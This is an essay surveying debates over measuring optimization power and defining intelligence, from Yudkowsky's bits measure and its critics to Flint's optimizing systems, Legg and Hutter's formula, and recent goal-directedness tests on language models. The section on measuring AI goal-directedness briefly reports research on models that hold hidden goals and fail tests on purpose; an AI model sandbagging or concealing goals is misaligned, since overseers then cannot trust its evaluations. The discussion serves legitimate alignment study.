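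Yudkowsky had argued that a highly optimized result is strong evidence for an optimizer, because it would be so surprising without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that this resembles a familiar mistake with p-values. We should compare the chance of exactly this result with an optimizer to its chance without one, rather than use the chance of doing *at least* this well without one. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing at least that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

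The commenter conceded that the argument works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Without optimization, each extra bit halves the chance of the result, so under that assumption each extra bit doubles the odds in favor of an optimizer. The objection is correct, and it shows why Yudkowsky's test needs an estimate of the optimizer's power as well as its preferences. Positing a 100-bit optimizer makes a 10-bit result harder to explain, so it lengthens the message.

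### Does it depend on who is looking?

Yudkowsky accepted that his test depends on the observer's knowledge. He wrote that a powerful enough mind might not need the intentional stance to predict people, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine.

Garrett Baker objected to this in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He said that learning how an agent works seems to make its results less optimized, and that an optimization algorithm seems to stop being one once its programmers know where it will end up. Altair answered that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, which doesn't require the observer to believe there is none. Baker replied that to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. He compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts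 the world, which would be a poor start for atomic theory.

Altair then distinguished the measure from the definition. On his view, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much it is optimizing. Similarly, length measures how much of an object there is but doesn't define what an object is. Another commenter objected that length seems to belong to the object, while the score in bits depends on a baseline that exists only in somebody's beliefs.

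If an observer learns more and halves their estimate of the chance that the room would be tidy without the tidying robot, they credit the robot with one more bit. More knowledge can therefore raise the score, which doesn't come from doubt about what the robot will do. Altair's distinction answers Baker's complaint about the bits, but Hanson's point still applies, because every change of state moves up *some* ordering.

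Some recent theoretical papers accept that attributing goals to a system depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and notes that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits the system. That claim goes too far if it covers how a system responds to disturbance. The observer affects whether a goal is the most useful description, but not whether the car still reaches the airport after a road closes.

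Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that the problem lies in the baseline. In the example of the drive to the airport, the baseline is a friend who turns at random, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect his friend to drive that way. If we sampled possible drives from his actual beliefs, the turns would vary, but the car would arrive on time in nearly all of them. To get the baseline, he has to forget the friend's competence while keeping his other beliefs, such as those about the streets. Demski suspected that any general procedure for this would already need a way to detect agents, in order to pick out which beliefs to forget. He therefore regarded the measure as a sanity check on agents we have already found, rather than a way to find them.

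A commenter replied that the baseline is sometimes just what we believed a moment ago. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses can compare the houses with that expectation, without having to forget anything. To judge a friend's competence, we can imagine how a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that people can often do this, but doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical version.

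Demski's own proposal replaces the imaginary baseline with an observer's actual beliefs. Suppose Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't. If Alice wanted to bet on the coin, she would copy Bob's bet. In general, Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice were she pursuing that goal herself. However, this test can fail to recognize agents who are less capable than Alice. A commenter pointed out that children are plainly agents, although adults do most things better. Demski answered that children surprise adults often enough to qualify, and that Alice can also judge from a deliberately more limited set of beliefs.

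### Looking inside, or disturbing from outside

Others wanted a criterion that doesn't depend on an observer's predictions. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) worried that programmers might train a neural network to earn high reward without realizing that the network itself searches for actions and judges them by a standard slightly different from theirs. He wanted to detect this from the code before anyone ran it. A test based on how hard the behavior is to predict wouldn't help, because anyone with the code can compute the behavior.

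Filan's title comes from an example Demski suggested. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with the cap on, so a definition based only on improbable results might count the cap as an optimizer for keeping water in the bottle. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's full test excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "optimizer". He was uneasy about excluding it this way, because a system can be a poor optimizer in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code.

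Filan's other example was his liver, which isn't optimizing his bank balance, even though he would earn nothing without it and it's hard to imagine how it could behave differently and make him much richer. The liver is too complex for a short mechanical description, and Filan thought that describing it as a money-maximizer would even be more precise than listing its work on digestion and toxins. One commenter didn't see why, and the doubt seems justified. Describing the liver that way wouldn't help anyone predict which proteins it makes, so the message-length rule gives the right answer here too.

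*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses a criterion of the kind Filan wanted. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This excludes the bottle cap because it does no such search.

The internal-search criterion also excludes much else, as Demski (2019) complained in *Selection vs Control*. He distinguished two kinds of process. *Selection* tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, as a search algorithm does. *Control* has only one attempt, and every step changes what is possible next, as when a heat-seeking missile follows its target. A thermostat controls the temperature without searching, and a plant achieves complicated things with no explicit target that anyone can point to. By this criterion, neither a plant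 nor a missile that steers by fixed formulas is an optimizer, however well it performs. A chess program does both, since it controls a game in which it can't take back moves and selects each move by searching through many.

The distinction also affects how easily we can measure optimization in Yudkowsky's bits. Selection has explicit candidates and an explicit scoring rule, so we can compare the output with a random candidate. With a controller like the missile, we see only the path it flies and have to imagine the others. Much of the argument about baselines is therefore about controllers.

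*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any point in a broad set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if someone removes a wall at night during construction, the builders replace it the next day. Flint applied the definition to the whole system, here the builders together with their materials, without first dividing it into an optimizer and a thing it optimizes.

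Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still converges on the same answer. But with the code he gave, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 makes the numbers grow without limit, so he wasn't quite right that any starting number would do. These exceptions fit his more general claim that every basin has an edge.

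A billiard table is not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where the others stop. Neither is a satellite in orbit, because it doesn't return if pushed out of its orbit. A tree is an optimizing system, since it grows toward full size even after losing branches. A capped bottle of water is not, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back. Flint rejected the question of whether the liver is an optimizer. A person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system, but no single part of that system need do the optimizing.

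A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though Yudkowsky would exclude it because he prefers the simpler mechanical account. Flint counted it as weak optimization. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over barriers makes the system a stronger optimizer, because it can then withstand many more kinds of disturbance. Dovetail also accepts such simple systems as optimizers but is mainly interested in agents. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen defines goal-directedness in much the same way, but he excludes the ball by requiring a system to be far from physical equilibrium. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), which studied how four simulated creatures respond to disturbance, suggests that researchers might one day use the shape of the basin to place all such systems on a single scale.

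Flint's criterion is the best of these for deciding whether something is optimizing, because it explains why each difficult case does or doesn't count. Demski had two fair reservations: the criterion suits a standing goal, like being president, better than a dated one, like becoming president in 2030, and it relies on disturbances that may never happen.

### Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems

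Since 2024 AI researchers have turned parts of these tests into measurements. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from Dennett and defines "maximum entropy goal-directedness", which is roughly how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it chooses at random. Suppose a rat at a fork can see which side the food is on. If it goes to the food every time, assuming that it wants food improves our predictions by 1 bit per choice. If it goes to the food nine times in ten, the improvement is about 0.53 bits. Because the measure compares this assumption with random choice and not with the best mechanical explanation, a toy car that always turns left gets the full score for the goal of turning left.

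Poor results can also come from a lack of ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They estimated each model's abilities on simple subtasks, predicted how well it should do on a larger task that combines them, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. A model would lose points if it can average repeated measurements when asked but stops after one when measuring is only a step in a longer task, but not if it can't average at all. On four such tasks, most of the models they tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than their abilities allowed.

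This measures pursuit of a goal that the experimenters assigned, so it doesn't show whether the model has another goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that serves those goals. Its experiments combine outside disturbances, as in Flint's criterion, with probes of what the model represents internally, which is closer to what Filan asked for.

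## From optimization power to a definition of intelligence

On 28 October 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization* rather than as a number of bits. He meant optimization that uses few resources and works on many kinds of problems. He had already asked for efficiency in a September post, and the objections to that post show why bits alone are not enough.

### Why bits are not enough

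Shane Legg, who had been working on a mathematical definition of machine intelligence and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised an objection in the comments on *Optimization*. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find. If the space is like a smooth hill with a single peak, a climber only has to keep going up. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there are no slopes to follow or the slopes lead the wrong way.

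Another commenter, Phil Goetz, suggested the search for the point closest to zero. Suppose a point has 100 coordinates, each with 1,024 possible values, including zero. Finding the point where every coordinate is zero scores 1,000 bits. But a program can try the values of one coordinate at a time and keep the best, so it needs at most 102,400 tests. With 200 coordinates, the score rises to 2,000 bits and the maximum number of tests doubles, whereas random guessing would take 2^1,000 times as many tries as before.

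A reader hoped to restate hard problems in the terms of easy ones so that their target sizes could be compared. Legg replied that anyone can make a problem easy by listing the outcomes from best to worst and picking the first, but that making the list already requires solving the problem.

Yudkowsky answered that how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses are three different things. People feel no effort in keeping their hearts beating, for example, although part of the brain works at it constantly. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work, after which they could win as many chess games as they liked by pressing a button. Winning had become effortless for them, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. Yudkowsky therefore compared Kasparov with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers.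 He compared the programmers, perhaps together with the economy that built the hardware, with natural selection.

Legg said that little of this was new to him. Yudkowsky had offered the score as a measure of a mind's power, but a simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

An example from a commenter named Toby supports Legg. A rule about neighboring digits leaves only two solutions among strings of ten million digits, so printing one scores almost ten million bits, more than composing a pleasant song. Yudkowsky's defense assumed that the solver could only submit strings and learn whether they passed. Under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader replied that this restriction changes the problem, and that the string would still be much easier than the song if the tester graded each attempt.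 Suppose the tester reports how many neighboring pairs obey the rule. A program that doesn't know the rule can work from left to right, flipping every digit beyond a given point and keeping the flip if the count goes up. Each flip settles one pair, so ten million tests are enough.

How easy the task is therefore depends on the problem and the feedback, not just on what people find obvious. Legg's objection refutes the description of the score as the power of a mind, but not its use as a measure of how small a target a process has hit.

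### Dividing by resources

Another commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if you ignore the resources it uses. Yudkowsky addressed this by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said we should count lines of code as spent rather than produced. Memory and processors are also resources a system uses, so a system that needs more of them for the same result is less intelligent.

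By this standard natural selection is stupid, even though it made butterflies, which human engineers can't make. Yudkowsky estimated that natural selection had used 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments, and he thought engineers with the same resources would produce vastly better designs.

Simply dividing bits by operations can mislead, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But blind guessing would take about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, tries to match the 40-bit mind, and about 2^80, or 1.2 × 10^24, to match the 80-bit mind. If each guess takes one operation, the 40-bit mind is hardly better than guessing, while the 80-bit mind needs some 600 billion times fewer operations than guessing. Yudkowsky accepted that the 80-bit mind was probably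 much better designed.

Division also makes Legg's problem worse. A program that prints Toby's string using one operation per digit achieves about one bit per operation, which is 25 billion times the ratio of either mind. Another of Yudkowsky's suggestions, measuring how much optimization it took to find the method, works better here. If a 200-bit program can print the string, a 200-bit program drawn at random has at least a 1 in 2^200 chance of doing so. Finding the method therefore takes at most 200 bits of optimization, however long the string is. This measure depends on the programming language, but it at least explains why printing the string seems like a small achievement.

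Robin Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense and called for a *production function*, which economists use to relate a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. A production function shows how much output one more unit of each input would add, an amount that can shrink as the inputs grow, while a single ratio gives only the average output per unit. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group very different tasks and inputs together, and to decide which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

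In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky asked whether dividing extra output by extra input was much less naive than dividing the totals. He also doubted that economists could supply the units. They can compare unlike goods by their market prices, but those prices rely on the judgment of hedge funds and other traders, who may value the goods badly. Information is especially hard to value because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. An observer can't take a mind's own valuations at face value either. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may be that useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processors.

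Yudkowsky conceded that dividing optimization power by resources was "handwaving", meant to make people pay attention to the resources used. He also said he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. A mind that does better with the same resources ranks higher. If one mind does better when both have a minute to think and the other does better when both have an hour, neither ranks above the other.

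Even to partially order minds, an observer must know how each would perform with the other's resources. A commenter noted that the example of 40 and 80 bits lacks this information. A production function would supply it, so Yudkowsky's concession brought him much of the way to Hanson's position, though neither had a way to choose the units.

### Limbs, money and passwords

A commenter on *Optimization* found it odd to define intelligence as the ability to shape the world, because a man would then become much less intelligent if he lost his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose optimization power, not intelligence. Limbs are resources that a mind uses, and someone who can still shape the world as they wish without them must be very intelligent.

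Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve far more than Einstein because he can think of an action that Einstein can't, not because he has more strength or social status. We can avoid rating him as more intelligent than Einstein by counting the money as a resource, since he then achieves a lot only by spending a lot. But the password is also knowledge, and knowledge usually counts toward intelligence, as it did for Lenat and Feigenbaum.

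A reader of Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) concluded that the definition would define power equally well. It defines intelligence only if we have already decided that money and nuclear warheads don't count as intelligence. Another commenter proposed separating intelligence from power by giving two programs the same computers and robots and seeing which gets more done. That works reasonably well for software, because people can move a program from one machine to another, which they can't do with a person. Even with software, someone has to decide whether a stored password belongs to the program or to its equipment.

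An observer can also judge a mind only if it has some way to act. When a reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent if nobody moved the pieces for it, Yudkowsky asked how anyone would then distinguish it from a heavy metal box. Another reader added that a tree near their home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate.

### Range across domains

Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could only play chess. Yudkowsky likened it to the bees and beavers in his June essay. A human who has watched bees and beavers can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

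Range matters most in a conflict. A tiger will chase a man who runs and wait below if he climbs a tree, but it cannot counter a tank or poisoned meat. Similarly, Kasparov could have stopped Deep Blue by kicking it off the table. This would have taken far less optimization than winning the game, but Deep Blue could neither foresee nor resist it. Yudkowsky wanted a definition of intelligence that counts such shortcuts, so he rejected chess skill as a measure.

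One reader objected that people have blind spots too, and offered mortgage-backed securities as the human equivalent of poisoned meat. Yudkowsky replied that selling someone a bad security is more like trying to outrun the tiger, because the victim can understand what is happening and fight back. He probably overestimated the victims, since banks were failing over such securities in October 2008, but the distinction holds because people can learn about a new kind of threat and the tiger can't.

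Natural selection has range, since it built both the bee and the beaver. It is inefficient because it has to test each design in the real world, whereas an engineer can rule out whole classes of designs by thinking about them. Deep Blue and any program that only prints Toby's string both lack range. The string-printing program's lack of range is the best answer to Legg, since dividing by resources would have ranked that program above nearly everything else.

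No mind works in every domain. The "no free lunch" theorems prove that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, because most possible problems have no pattern to exploit. So Yudkowsky described the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". That domain is very broad, but he didn't provide a measure of breadth or a rule for counting domains. It is unclear, for example, whether chess and checkers are one domain or two. Toby asked for a worked example that would put a number on intelligence, not just on optimization power. A later commenter suggested measuring how far from its original domain an agent can carry a method, but this requires a way to measure the distance between domains.

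### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg had his own answer to the problem of range. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also contrasted Kasparov with Deep Blue: if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. In their mathematical version, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. Its intelligence is

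Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays within that range. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that excels only at a single game therefore scores low, unless the game is extremely simple.

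Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, the formula assigns a number to range. But nobody can calculate that number, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested measures of complexity that also account for running time.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the agent's efficiency out of their definition. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and critics asked whether such a machine would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care whether an agent was clever or absurdly wasteful, provided it succeeded in a huge range of environments. Everyday usage partly supports this view. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader on a thousandth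 of the resources, and said that people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. Yudkowsky's version suits a different purpose, which is to distinguish good design from abundant resources.

The two definitions also treat goals differently. In Legg and Hutter's framework, rewards come from the environment, so all agents pursue the same thing and their scores are comparable. Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds that want different things, including minds whose preferences an observer has to infer. He couldn't average their utilities, because utilities have no common scale. An IQ test wouldn't work either, because it takes humans as its standard. He compared using one to the Wright brothers designing an airplane using a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon.

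The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcomed judging decisions across many environments but rejected Legg and Hutter's weights. They knew of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they doubted that people even agree on what "simple" means. The criticism is fair, but some choice of unequal weights is unavoidable, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. The weights play the same role as the baseline in Yudkowsky's formula, and changing them can change which of two agents scores higher.

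Dominitz and Manski start from a rule that needs no weights. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees on rejecting dominated actions, but there is usually no single best choice among the rest. Applied to whole agents, the rule gives another partial ordering, much like the one Yudkowsky thought he might have to accept.

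### Later versions of the definition

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked with Yudkowsky, kept all the parts of his definition. They defined intelligence as the ability to shape the world to one's preferences, efficiently and in many domains.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, built up the definition in the same way, from power to range to efficiency, but was less committed to it. He was writing about the possibility that machines able to design better machines would improve very quickly. He warned that his definition might not suit this question, since the smallness of a target corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record. He also thought it unwise to build a theory into the question. In his example, someone who asks why fire is hot should point to the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks, rather than define fire as the release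 of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. He likewise settled for describing intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome, so it is Yudkowsky's earlier notion of optimization without the measurement in bits. The 2008 definition treated prediction only as a means to steering, but the book treats the two as equals.

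A LessWrong post of late 2025 proposed saying "relentless, creative resourcefulness" instead of "intelligence". One commenter thought this meant much the same as the older definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization". An optimizer is relentless because it keeps looking for the best solution and ignores conventional boundaries, and resourceful because it finds resources in unexpected domains. The new phrase better conveys what it would be like to face such a system as an opponent, but it is even harder to measure.

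Current AI models have the range that Deep Blue lacked, since a single language model can write programs, translate between languages and explain a contract. But measuring their optimization power in bits requires a baseline. If such a model steers a robot through a household task that random commands to the robot's joints would complete once in a thousand attempts, success represents about 10 bits of optimization, or about 20 if random commands would succeed once in a million.
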